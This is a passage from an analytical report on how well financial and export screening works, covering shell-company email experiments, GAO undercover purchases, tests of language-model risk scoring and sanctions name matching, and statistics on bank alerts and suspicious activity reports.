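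Practice did not improve in the decade between the two rounds. The share of emails that led to an offer of a company with no identification required rose from 8.7% to 10%. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of emails, while outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. A customer needed about 10 approaches to get an untraceable company in the second round, compared with 11 in the first.

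Those differences are small, and the two groups of firms were not the same. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time, which may have brought in more firms that never serve foreigners. Some firms had also closed, and others had opened. The experiment had no comparison group of countries that left their laws unchanged, so it can't show what would have happened without reform, but its results make a large improvement unlikely.

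Britain and the European Union promoted a popular reform, public registers of beneficial owners, that does not require proof of identity. The British register included a Mr. Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven." Such registers would not have affected the results of the email experiment, which measured only whether firms asked for documents, but they might still help investigators who compare them with other records.

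A country's laws were only weakly related to whether its firms asked customers for a passport. Among jurisdictions with at least ten replies, the legal score for 2010 accounted for 17% of the variation in how well firms complied in the first round. FATF's own assessments were even less predictive. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the grades that FATF gave countries with the behavior of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. The grades explained virtually none of the variation on two of the three relevant standards, and less than 4% on the third.

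### Banks that accept or reject

Company-formation firms can be as small as one person, and some governments do not regulate them. Banks have compliance departments and risk very large fines, so one might expect them to do better. To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, asked roughly 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for their twelve shell companies. Because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, they used their real names, real companies and truthful accounts of past business. One of the three researchers was the beneficial owner.

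The researchers varied the risk by changing the company's home country and by adding sentences to some emails. The companies came from Australia and New Zealand (the low-risk comparison), the United States, Britain, two offshore centers, two countries with a reputation for corruption (Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea), and Pakistan, which represented terrorism-financing risk. In one version of the added text, the customer explained that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. They also varied the amount of business the company reported, from more than $500,000 to more than $30 million, to see whether richer customers got easier treatment.

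Banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 emails. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent the same banks a harmless question, and about 75% had ignored it. They then tried to phone 95 of the silent banks, and more than three-quarters were unreachable. As with the company-formation firms, most of the non-responses came from banks that don't answer strangers.

The effects of risk were small. The demand for secrecy led to significantly more refusals and fewer offers of an account, whether or not the bank asked for the owner's identity. The Pakistani companies had the same effect and also received fewer replies. Bangladeshi and Papuan companies received fewer replies than Australian ones, but so did companies from everywhere else, including the United States. The corruption risk did not significantly change refusals or identity checks. Offshore companies faced identity checks less often, the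 opposite of what the rules intend. A sixty-fold difference in revenue had no significant effect. The 116 scholars asked to forecast the results expected many more effects, and much larger ones.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude in *Banking bad?*, the published version, that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high- and low-risk customers. When the banks did react, they turned the customer away. A bank following the risk-based approach would have asked a riskier customer for more evidence, much as BIS expects an exporter to question the bakery before deciding. The banks appear to have skipped that step and so missed the chance to learn whether the customer had a good explanation.

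Refusal seems right for the secrecy version, however. A bank must identify the owner, and this customer had already said the owner would stay hidden, so the bank had little left to ask. The Pakistani companies are better evidence that banks habitually just accept or refuse customers, since the bank could have asked them for more documents.

The study attributes the pattern to organizational routine. Banks write manuals, checklists and templates so that employees do not improvise, and many of the replies were generic texts. Staff who follow these materials will treat most new companies alike, even when the rules call for finer distinctions. This explanation fits the results better than simple greed, because a bank that knowingly took risks for money should have been more interested in the $30 million customer.

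One result counts against the explanation that staff were following routines. The authors had expected small, lightly regulated intermediaries to respond more to risk because they would have fewer scripts, but these firms were even less sensitive to it than the banks. Small firms may have routines too, or they may have had less to fear. Nobody in the experiment observed the staff at work, so routine remains a plausible inference.

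Routine could also explain why about a third of the replies that required identity documents did not specify that these had to belong to the company's owner. An employee can easily tick a box for a passport copy, but needs judgment to establish that the passport's holder really controls the company. Professional stand-ins, known as nominees, sell the use of their names to companies they do not control, and some act as directors of hundreds of companies. In the World Bank report *Signatures for Sale*, Nielson and Sharman (2022) used thousands of similar test emails to study how nominees help conceal owners.

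### From an email to an open account

The experiments record how banks and firms answer a first email, but some screening may happen later. A bank that sends every inquirer the same list of documents may still examine a Bangladeshi company closely once it applies, when a different department usually takes over. A firm that omits identity documents from its price quote may ask for them when the customer orders. In either case the experiments would make screening look worse than it is. They could also make it look better than it is, because they count a firm as compliant once it asks for a passport copy, whether or not it would notice a forgery.

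Sharman bought shell companies himself, and a journalist from the US broadcaster NPR repeated the exercise in 2012, according to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*. The firm in Belize carried out the identity checks, and the one in Delaware supplied the company without asking anything. This matches the email results, though it is only two purchases. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) describes the bank study's original plan to open some of the accounts, wire money between them and send a former white-collar crime investigator to ask in person in seven financial centers.

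The test customers also differ from real offenders. Few terrorist financiers would mention a Saudi charity in their first email, so the researchers made the warning signs easier to see than usual. Firms that missed these signs would probably do worse against someone who hid them. In the bank study, however, the companies were honest, so a bank that looked beyond a Pakistani address and checked the owner would have found a professor and been right to open the account. The experiments measure how institutions react to indicators, which equals their detection rate only if real offenders show the same indicators.

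### Undercover purchases of controlled goods

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, completed its purchases. In the testimony *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, Kutz (2009) describes how GAO investigators set up a front company with a website and a rented mailbox in the United States, then tried to buy twelve items that foreign governments or terrorist groups were known to want. In 2008, GAO agents had bought F-14 aircraft parts and night-vision goggles on eBay and Craigslist. In the later test, they went to manufacturers and distributors.

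They bought ten of the items for about $14,300 in total. A distributor lent them the radios for free. They decided against buying the oscilloscope because of its price, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through.

| Item | Price | What the seller required |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered spark gap (can detonate nuclear weapons) | $735 | A form with the buyer's name and end use |
| Oscilloscope (some versions useful in weapons development) | Over $7,500, quote only | No verification |
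| Accelerometer (usable in "smart" bombs) | $2,766 | A statement of end use and a promise not to export |
| Ten line receivers (similar parts turn up in roadside bombs) | $248 | No verification |
| Inclinometer (usable in roadside bombs) | $548 | No verification |
| Gyro chip (steers guided missiles) | $3,146 | An end-user agreement |
| Two Ka-band amplifiers (military radar) | $227 | An end-user agreement |
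| Infrared US flag patches | $78 | Name, credit card and address |
| Marine Corps-type body armor | $2,417 | Military ID |
| Night-vision monocular | $3,600 | A signed dealer agreement |
| Two encrypted radios | Free loan | A copy of a driver's license |
| F-16 engine computer (used) | $570 | Driver's license and an end-user agreement |

Export law did not require any of these sellers to check a buyer inside the United States unless they had reason to know that the buyer planned an illegal export. GAO was therefore testing voluntary screening, and its results don't show how carefully the same firms would treat a foreign order that needed a license. The gyro chip's maker, for instance, trained its staff in export rules and warned the buyer that exports were restricted.

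Several sellers did more checks than the law required, but these failed mostly because the sellers had no good way to verify what buyers told them. The investigators used ordinary commercial software to make the military ID for the body armor purchase. The body armor distributor noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed and called the credit card company, which could confirm that the card was valid but not that the customer was real. The seller of the F-16 computer ran a public-records check on the fictitious buyer and saw nothing suspicious. The signed end-user agreements would not have helped prosecutors much either, because the signers' identities were fictitious.

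Other sellers did not apply their own rules. The distributor of the flag patches advertised that it checked military ID but did not ask for one. The night-vision seller's rule was to supply only the military and police, but it accepted the bogus company as a dealer, which gave the investigators access to far more than one monocular.

The inclinometer's manufacturer told GAO that he had seen none of the Commerce Department's published red flags in the order, and GAO agreed. A small purchase at list price, paid by credit card and delivered within the country, looks like ordinary business. The firms in the shell company experiments mostly did not act on the obvious warning signs they received, whereas this manufacturer could have applied the official checklist perfectly and still made the sale.

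GAO then tested the border by mailing dummy versions of several items, including the gyro chip and the accelerometer, to a country known as a transshipment point. The manufacturers helped it obtain the dummies, which it sent in plain boxes with falsified paperwork. Foreign police confirmed that the boxes arrived sealed and sent them back. US officials were not surprised, because they have no practical way to search every parcel. Kutz concluded that the government has to stop such purchases at the source.

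Twelve successes out of twelve do not show that the industry's detection rate is zero. GAO chose the items and sellers itself, and Kutz does not report how many sellers, if any, turned the investigators away. The orders were also small. The investigators obtained quotes for up to 100 more spark gaps and 400 more flag patches but did not place those orders. Real smugglers often need to buy in bulk, and a bulk purchase by an unknown company might have prompted questions.

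But real smugglers had already succeeded with some of the same goods. Seven of the items had featured in criminal cases over illegal exports. According to a 2008 indictment, people had bought inclinometers from the same manufacturer that GAO used and shipped them through other countries to Iran.

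## Tests on labelled data

Researchers compare screening methods on labelled data, which are records that someone has already marked as illicit or innocent, or as high or low risk. Each method scores the same cases, and the researchers check the scores against the labels. GAO's purchases could not show whether another way of screening the same orders would have caught the fictitious buyer.

Researchers usually summarize the result as an AUC, the probability that a method scores a random high-risk case above a random low-risk one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a method with a high AUC can still produce alerts that are nearly all false. The hypothetical payment firm's screen, which flagged 90% of offenders and 1% of innocent customers, would have an AUC of about 0.945, although 99% of its alerts were for innocent customers.

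### Counting red flags and reading them in context

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, tested a checklist on 195,789 synthetic bank customers. Scotiabank, a large Canadian bank, curated the data and rated 2.82% of the customers as high risk. Each customer has an occupation, an age and a record of cash transactions, e-mail money transfers (a common way for Canadians to pay each other) and wires. The researchers turned indicators published by FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency, into eight flags that software can compute:

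| Red flag | Present if the customer | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring | Made two or more cash deposits of $9,000 to just under $10,000 | 0.5% |
| Large cash deposit | Deposited $10,000 or more in cash at once | 3.0% |
| Large foreign wire | Sent or received a wire of $10,000 or more across the border | 3.7% |
| Any foreign wire | Sent or received any wire across the border | 9.5% |
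| Frequent cash | Made 11 or more cash deposits | 0.9% |
| Many senders | Received e-mail transfers from 9 or more people | 4.0% |
| Many recipients | Sent e-mail transfers to 7 or more people | 4.5% |
| Pass-through | Paid out within 10% of what came in, on above-median volume | 2.5% |

FINTRAC gives no amounts for the last four. For three of them, the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of customers who use that kind of transaction.

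Scoring customers by their number of flags, roughly as rule-based monitoring does, gave an AUC of 0.830. The shares in the table imply that at least three-quarters of customers have no flags, so the count cannot rank them. The count also leaves out who the customer is. In the data, a teacher who received a small wire from abroad has the same flag and the same score as an unemployed person who sent out five times as much money as came in.

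An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, ranked customers better than a count of official warning signs, with an AUC of 0.898. It repeatedly splits the customers at random and treats a customer as unusual if only a few splits separate them from everyone else. It uses no labels and has no information about money laundering.

In JevRisk, software computes the flags, and then a language model called Jev reads them alongside the customer's occupation, age and a summary of the account. Jev estimates the probability that the occupation in itself makes the customer a high money-laundering risk, and the probability that the customer is a high risk. The score is the product of the two. The teacher scored 0.002 and the unemployed customer 0.041, and the bank also rated the unemployed customer as the higher risk. JevRisk's AUC was 0.923. It needs no labeled examples, and rating every customer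 costs about $9.

A bank reviews only the customers at the top of a ranking, so the cases found among them matter more to the bank than the AUC. The table compares the methods on the same test customers and adds two models trained on labeled customers. The last column is calculated from the top-5% figures and the base rate.

| Method | AUC | High-risk customers found in top 5% | Found in top 10% | Share of top 5% rated high risk |
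|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 3% |
| Red-flag count | 0.830 | 37.7% | 58.0% | 21% |
| Isolation forest | 0.898 | 46.4% | 69.6% | 26% |
| JevRisk | 0.923 | 49.3% | 71.5% | 28% |
| TabPFN, 1,000 labels | 0.923 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 36% |
| Boosted trees, 38,712 labels | 0.957 | 76.2% | 87.9% | 43% |

A bank with 100,000 such customers and time to review 5,000 would find about 1,060 of the 2,820 high-risk ones by counting flags and about 1,390 with JevRisk. But the data do not clearly show whether JevRisk or the isolation forest is better at the top of the ranking. Yang and colleagues conclude that their system equals or beats models trained on about a thousand labeled customers. This holds for the AUC, which measures the whole ranking, although analysts would review only a small part of it. TabPFN, a model designed for small tables of data, had the same AUC with 1,000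 labels and found considerably more of the high-risk customers in the top 5%.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. Without the red flags, JevRisk's AUC fell only from 0.923 to 0.911, so the profile and account summary already contained most of the information in the flags. Averaging the plain flag count with the model's judgment of the occupation gave an AUC of 0.902. Adding this one fact about the customer achieved about three-quarters of JevRisk's improvement over the count alone.

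### Ratings and outcomes

The label in this test is the bank's own risk rating. No court, police force or investigator established that any of these customers laundered money, and the customers are synthetic. The bank's rating probably rests on much the same facts that the flags and the language model use, such as occupation, cash and foreign wires, so part of the 0.830 may reflect that overlap. The transaction data are also limited. They have no dates, so the researchers could not test rules about speed, and half of the active customers made three transactions or fewer.

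Yang and colleagues ran the same system on two sets of real loans, labelled by whether the borrower had trouble repaying. For these loans, the flags followed the European Banking Authority's early-warning indicators, such as late payments and many new debts.

| Method | AUC, Home Credit loans | AUC, Lending Club loans |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.556 | 0.544 |
| Indicator count | 0.587 | 0.574 |
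| JevRisk | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Best model trained on all labels | 0.720 | 0.681 |

Counting official indicators was only slightly better than chance. Among the Home Credit applicants, the 5% with the most flags included 8.1% of the bad borrowers, compared with the 5% expected from a random sample of that size. Reading the flags in context again improved detection, but from a much lower starting point, and the anomaly detector did worse than the count.

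Repayment trouble is a poor stand-in for crime. It often follows from a later illness or job loss that no application form could reveal, which lowers the accuracy any method can reach. The researchers also withheld the credit scores that a lender would normally use. Even so, the contrast is a reason to distrust high AUCs from tests in which the label is itself an institution's opinion.

### Matching names against a sanctions list

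Name matching largely avoids this problem, because researchers can build pairs of names knowing which ones refer to the same party. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve staff, took 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. It paired each one with an identical copy, an unrelated entry and two harder variants, for a total of 2,756 pairs. One harder variant is the same party written differently, such as "N.P.C. Int'l" for "NPC International", and the other is a different party with similar text, such as "NVC International".

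Ordinary fuzzy matching does badly on these. A common method counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. By that count, "NVC International" is one letter away from the sanctioned name, while the sanctioned company's own abbreviation is many letters away. A compliance officer who raises the matching threshold to remove the false match will lose the true one first.

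The researchers asked language models from four developers to score each pair from 0 to 100, and compared the results with those of several fuzzy matching methods. The best fuzzy method standardised the text, for example by changing "ltd" to "limited", and then used a weighted combination of several algorithms. Across realistic thresholds, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than this method and detected about 11% more of the true matches. Smaller models from the same developers produced 80% fewer false positives than the fuzzy method, with the same gain in detection as the larger models. Most of the language models' scores were near 0 or 100, so the choice of threshold made little difference.

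Suppose a firm's fuzzy matching raises 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are true. If the study's percentages held, reviewers would instead get 10 true alerts and 80 false ones, and the share of alerts that are true would rise from 0.9% to 11%. This estimate is rough, because half the pairs in the test were true matches and many of the rest were deliberately difficult, whereas most people screened by a real payments system are strangers with unrelated names.

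The cost is time. The larger models took about three minutes for 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds, a difference of more than four orders of magnitude. At 0.45 seconds a comparison, checking one payment against 10,000 listed names would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a tiered design:

1. If the two strings are identical, the system reports a match.
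2. If not, it computes a fuzzy score. Below 45 it reports no match, and above 98 it reports a match.
3. It sends only the pairs in between to a language model.

This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest models halved the remaining time. The savings would probably be larger in practice, where a much smaller share of pairs falls in the uncertain middle. The researchers chose the cut-offs of 45 and 98 from results on their own data, so a bank would have to set its own.

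The test is easier than the real task in some respects. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the difficult variants, and the researchers checked them by hand. They therefore used only ten countries whose languages and addresses they felt able to judge: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. However, Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi account for most of OFAC's lists. The researchers also left out people's names, because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them. List matching has the most trouble with transliterated personal names, so the 92% figure covers the easier part of the problem.

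### The UK regulator's synthetic names

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested how firms' own systems handle such names. According to UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact*, the FCA indicated in July 2022 that it had begun rolling out a tool that has firms load synthetic data into their screening systems. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* describes a first assessment of over 90 firms, including banks, insurers and payment companies. Macfarlanes' *FCA publishes systems and controls advice on sanctions* (2026) notes that a report of May 28, 2026, covers over 150 firms.

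In the later tests, systems identified the right sanctioned party in 90% of exact-match cases and in 75% of cases with small changes such as a different spelling, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Review of Firms' Sanctions Systems and Controls* (2026) reports that one-word names, digits, titles and non-Latin characters also caused trouble.

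The 90% figure is more surprising, because even the crudest software should find a test name that is identical to a listed one. Most of the failures must therefore come from something other than the matching method. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) gives likely causes. The FCA found errors and omissions in lists from outside vendors, errors introduced as data moved between systems, and firms that were slow to load updates. A language model would help with the variants, but it cannot match a name that is missing from the firm's copy of the list.

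Both percentages concern detection. A firm could raise the 75% by loosening its threshold, and would pay for it in false alerts.

### Real alerts from banks

Researchers who want to test laundering detection on real data need a bank's cooperation. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, had it from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained a model on transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months. The test set contained four kinds of transaction:

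| Kind | Number |
|---|---|
| Normal transactions, chosen at random, that raised no alert | 2,410 |
| Alerts that staff dismissed after a simple check | 2,186 |
| Alerts that led to a full case but no report | 224 |
| Transactions that the bank reported to the authorities | 147 |

DNB's rules and staff had produced 147 reports from 2,557 alerts, so 94% of the alerts were false. The model used about 1,100 variables, including each party's background, two months of transactions and the outcomes of earlier alerts, to estimate how likely the bank was to report a transaction. Its AUC was 0.907 on the whole test set but 0.822 on the alerts alone, because the rules had already removed the transactions that are easiest to tell apart from laundering. An AUC on alerts and an AUC on all customers, like JevRisk's, therefore measure tasks of different difficulty.

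Staff who worked through the existing alerts in no particular order would have to check about 2,430 of them to find 95% of the reportable transactions. If they followed the model's ranking, they would check about 1,560, or 36% fewer. If the bank accepted finding 80%, the reduction would be 51%. At the 95% level, about 91% of the transactions checked using the ranking would still not be reportable.

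Jullum and colleagues also found that banks should keep their dismissed alerts. When they left these out and trained the model only on reported and normal transactions, its AUC on alerts fell from 0.822 to 0.706. A model trained this way learns what makes a transaction look unusual, which the rules already detect, but little about why experienced investigators dismiss most unusual transactions. Banks do not always store dismissed alerts, since staff do not need them day to day.

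Results from a Danish bank, Spar Nord, were weaker. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) used 20,000 alerts, training models on those from 2020 and testing them on those from 2021. The best AUC was about 0.755. The models saw only summaries of each client's transactions, with no background information or alert history, which may explain much of the gap with DNB's 0.822, though the banks and their rules also differ.

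The Danish team also built a synthetic copy of the data that other researchers can use. On real alerts, the boosted-tree method scored 0.755 after training on real data but only 0.631 after training on synthetic data. The ranking of the methods carried over reasonably well, so a synthetic test like Yang's is better evidence of which method is best than of how well it will perform.

### The missing labels

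Both banks' labels are flawed because a transaction can be marked as reportable only if an old rule first raised an alert on it. DNB's investigators never looked at the 2,410 normal transactions, and the researchers counted them as innocent. That is sensible when laundering is rare, but a new model is then marked wrong for flagging a launderer whom the rules missed. The 95% in the Norwegian test is a share of what the existing system had already caught. If the rules catch 40% of the laundering that passes through a bank, a model that keeps 95% of those cases catches 38%, with less work, and the study's figures would not show the 62% that it misses.

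*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) sets out two assumptions a bank must make to use a model trained on old alerts to raise new ones. The first is that, given everything the model knows about a client, whether an old rule flagged that client provides no further information about guilt. The second is that every kind of launderer had some chance of triggering the old rules, which is harder to believe. If a bank's rules look only at cash, someone who launders entirely by wire will never trigger an alert or be labelled, so a model trained on the bank's alerts has no example to learn from. The same problem affects any screen that learns from its own reviewed alerts, including the misuse classifiers that AI model providers run.

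The labels on the alerts are uncertain too, because each bank sees only its own part of a scheme. In an example from Danmarks Nationalbank's *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering*, someone pays an intermediary at a second bank, and the intermediary's accomplices withdraw the money in small amounts and return it as cash. An analyst at either bank could reasonably dismiss the alert, which then enters the training data labelled as innocent.

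A bank could fill the gap by investigating a random sample of customers whom no rule has flagged. But if one customer in 10,000 is an offender, it would need at least 10,000 investigations to expect to find one. It could get by with fewer investigations by choosing the cases that would improve the model most. Deng and colleagues, whose work Jensen and Iosifidis review, easily beat random selection this way, but they tested it on only 92 accounts. Badal-Valero and colleagues studied 335 suppliers of a company on trial for money laundering, 23 of whom investigators had identified as colluders. They trained models that treated the rest as honest, then looked for suppliers that the models "wrongly" flagged, on the theory that hidden colluders would be among them.

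Synthetic data are another way to include launderers who were never flagged, because whoever generates the data knows every launderer. Hong, Lim and Kim (2026), in *DOiT*, applied a rule-based gate to two synthetic benchmarks. The gate selected accounts by the size and speed of transfers, the balance of money in and out, and the number of counterparties.

| | AMLWorld | AMLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the test | 141,389 | 2,176 |
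| Accounts involved in laundering | 1,213 | 288 |
| Accounts that the gate selected | 6,057 | 1,926 |
| Detection rate | 36.9% | 98.6% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 87% |

The 98.6% on AMLNet came with a very high false positive rate, which can be calculated from the other figures. The gate selected nearly every account, so it hardly discriminated at all. On AMLWorld it flagged launderers about nine times as often as other accounts, which is respectable for simple rules, but it missed 63% of them. An analyst or model that re-ranks only the selected accounts cannot recover those. A test on reviewed alerts would not show this loss, which here is larger than any gain from ranking the alerts better.

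It is hard to judge how far the AMLWorld figure applies to real banks. The labels count both the sender and the receiver of a laundering transfer as offenders, so some of them may be bystanders, and the patterns come from a simulator. Hong and colleagues also tested letting a model that is good at tracing money flows choose which accounts to review. This often made a good review queue worse, because the neighbors of suspicious accounts displaced accounts that were more likely to be guilty. Finding the right people to review and working out what they did with the money are separate skills, so a high score on one is poor evidence of the other.

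### Offenders who do not react

In all of these tests, the offenders' behavior was fixed before anyone applied the new method. That is fair for comparing how well methods use a given set of records, and the tests fairly consistently show that methods that take the customer's circumstances into account need fewer reviews to find the same cases. Testing on later months, as the DNB study did, also allows for ordinary changes in behavior, but not for people changing what they do because a bank has adopted the method.

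Much of JevRisk's advantage over the flag count came from occupation, which customers declare themselves when they open an account. A launderer who learns that the bank rates some occupations as riskier can easily claim to be a teacher, at least until the bank asks for proof such as a payslip. Honest customers in the riskier occupations would still declare them and receive the extra scrutiny. Hardt and colleagues' result implies that the best rule would ignore an occupation that nobody verifies.

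The name-matching tests have the same limit. They use the kinds of misspellings and abbreviations that careless clerks produce, which some evaders also rely on. Exact, fuzzy and language-model matching all fail when a sanctioned owner moves property to a new company with an unrelated name. The FCA's *Synthetic data anti money laundering project report* (2026), on artificial data for testing laundering detection, lists changes in criminal behavior among the risks ahead.

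How fast offenders would adapt is an empirical question, and they may know less than banks fear. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tested a bank's real data for signs that launderers knew its internal alert thresholds and found none. This raises confidence in that bank's thresholds but doesn't prove that they work. The thresholds were also secret, whereas the indicators behind JevRisk's eight flags are on a government website.

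## Counts from banks' running systems

Banks count things like how many alerts their screening software raises in a year, how many reports staff file and, sometimes, how often an investigator asks about a report. These counts come from real customers, including any launderers who have adapted to the rules, so they avoid the main weakness of tests on old records. But like those tests, they leave out every launderer who never triggers an alert.

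### From alert to follow-up

The best-known figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. The institute lobbies for large banks, which want lighter reporting duties, and the surveyed banks supplied the numbers. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The banks that record inquiries from law enforcement reported that a median of 4% of their SARs led to an inquiry.

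| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16,000,000 | |
| SARs filed | about 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs that led to an inquiry | about 25,600, if the median held for all | 4% |

On these figures, about one alert in 625 led an investigator to contact the bank. About 96% of alerts ended without a report, close to the 94% at DNB in Norway and the 90–95% that bankers usually quote.

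The ratio of 1 in 625 is only illustrative, because the table combines figures that are not fully comparable. The second 4% is the median among banks that track inquiries, and the rate could have been different at other banks or at one very large bank. Alerts and SARs also do not correspond one to one. One SAR may draw on a dozen alerts about the same customer, while another may start with a teller's suspicion and no alert. The inquiry rate also includes only cases where someone contacted the bank, so it leaves out an agent who finds a SAR in FinCEN's database and uses it without contacting the bank.

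The survey also has figures for two popular indicators. Banks that sort their alerts by type said that 18% concerned structuring, and that 3,545 of the resulting SARs led to an inquiry. If all 19 banks sorted their alerts, that is about one inquiry for every 800 structuring alerts. If only some did, the rate is higher. The banks also rated about 2.36 million customers as "high risk." A median of roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and 0.3% were the subject of an inquiry. We can't tell from this whether the rating works, because the institute's summary doesn't give the same figures for ordinary customers. An inquiry rate of 0.3% would be impressive if the rate among ordinary customers were 0.01%, but the rating would be worthless if their rate were also 0.3%.

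European evidence on the same steps is thinner. EY (2018), a survey of compliance leaders in Europe and neighbouring regions, found that low SAR filing rates "remain prevalent" and that rates differ considerably between sectors. DNB's rate of about 6% is also low.

The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on anti-money-laundering compliance and spent about $2.4 billion a year. That comes to $3,750 for each SAR, although the money also paid for identity checks, cash reports and training. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts the time spent on each SAR at 21.41 hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours.

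An independent figure supports the banks' estimate. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which examined costs at 11 banks, reports that one very large bank spent $499 per SAR on staff and outside help, from monitoring to filing. That works out to about $23 an hour over the banks' 21.41 hours, which is a believable wage, but about $250 an hour over FinCEN's 1.98 hours. The figure comes from one bank in one year, and FinCEN may not have meant to include the time staff spend on alerts that don't lead to a SAR.

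### True matches with the sanctions list

The institute's survey also contains one of the lowest hit rates published for a screen. When the banks checked wires, customers and related parties against OFAC's lists, the median share of true matches was 0.00004%. Some banks found no true customer matches. The survey's participants employed over 915 people and spent roughly $173 million on US sanctions compliance.

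The figure's meaning depends on its denominator. The institute's summary links it to the screening of wires and accounts, so it probably means one true match for every 2.5 million items screened. If it were a share of alerts, reviewers would have to clear about 2.5 million false alerts for each true match. Vendors usually quote shares of alerts. For example, the trade outlet FF News reports a screening vendor's estimate that 5–15% of screened items raise an alert and that over 99.6% of these alerts are false.

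Standard Chartered screened more than 157 million transactions for sanctions in 2019, according to a statement quoted by the payments outlet PYMNTS. At the survey's median rate, a bank of that size would find about 63 true matches a year. If 5% of the transactions raised an alert, staff would have to find those 63 among nearly 8 million alerts.

The software may find few true matches because there are few to find. The UK regulator's tests with synthetic names found that firms' systems caught 90% of exact matches and 75% of slightly altered ones. If American banks do about as well, correcting for the misses would raise the rate of true matches only from 0.00004% to about 0.00005%. It seems that almost nobody on the list tries to use a large bank under a recognizable version of their own name. The list may be succeeding in making it hard for sanctioned people to bank openly, or they may now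 be using other people's names.

Nobody can make the same correction for money laundering, because no regulator has measured what share of launderers banks' monitoring rules catch.

### How many investigations the reports start

The number of reports has grown since the survey. GAO counted more than 2.3 million SARs in 2019. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 4.8 million for that year. It also lists 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are routine for cash transactions over $10,000 and require no suspicion.

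The most detailed figures on what became of the reports come from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), which pursues money laundering and drug trafficking as well as tax crimes. Of all the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a filing from a financial institution, but 88.6% had at least one such filing on the main subject.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that 28.7 million reports of all kinds led to only about 275 criminal investigations and cost financial institutions about $59 billion a year.

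Anthony's estimate of 275 is too low for what it describes. Anthony assumed that IRS-CI opened 2,631 cases, the average of earlier years, but *IRS-CI Annual Report 2025* (IRS Criminal Investigation, 2025) lists 1,412 non-tax and 1,380 tax investigations, and The Washington Times (2025) gives the same total of 2,792. Anthony also presents the estimate as covering every kind of report, but it counts only cases that began with a SAR, which were 89.3% of those that began with a filing.

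| | Anthony's estimate | With the actual number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 2,631 | 2,792 |
| Started by any filing (11.7%) | 308 | 327 |
| Started by a SAR (89.3% of those) | 275 | 292 |

Even after the correction, 292 cases amount to only one for every 16,400 SARs. A bigger problem is that the comparison sets reports sent to the whole government against the new cases of one agency with roughly 2,000 agents. FinCEN says that 464 agencies can search its database. The comparison also includes cash reports, which make up three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports and are filed regardless of suspicion.

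Nobody has published how many cases SARs start at the other agencies. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to BSA Reports" in fiscal 2025 and that 2,795 were convicted, but "tied to" could mean that a report led agents to the suspect or that agents found one in a search after the arrest. As Anthony points out, FinCEN did not say how many FBI investigations began with a report.

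### Starting a case and helping one

The two IRS-CI percentages are compatible because most of the filings relate to cases that began with something else, such as an informant or a tax audit. The survey of banks supports this. If 4% of today's SARs led to an inquiry, that would be about 190,000 inquiries a year, several hundred times the number of cases IRS-CI opened because of a SAR. Most such inquiries presumably come from detectives who already have a suspect.

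Anthony argues that this undermines the case for the system, which assumes that crimes would go unnoticed unless banks reported their customers. If the records are mostly useful after police have noticed a crime, police could get them with a warrant. Anthony recounts a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who was delighted to hear that the FBI used the data and asked what for. The FBI told him it was a good place to find a verified name and address.

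But a warrant requires investigators to know which bank to ask. A detective with a suspect's name can search the database and find accounts, associates and addresses at institutions nobody had thought of. For a 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 federal personnel at six agencies, and about 57% responded. It found that 72% of the personnel who conducted investigations had used the filings in that work, and 59% of those who started investigations had used them to do so. GAO also found that other sources of the same information were often less efficient.

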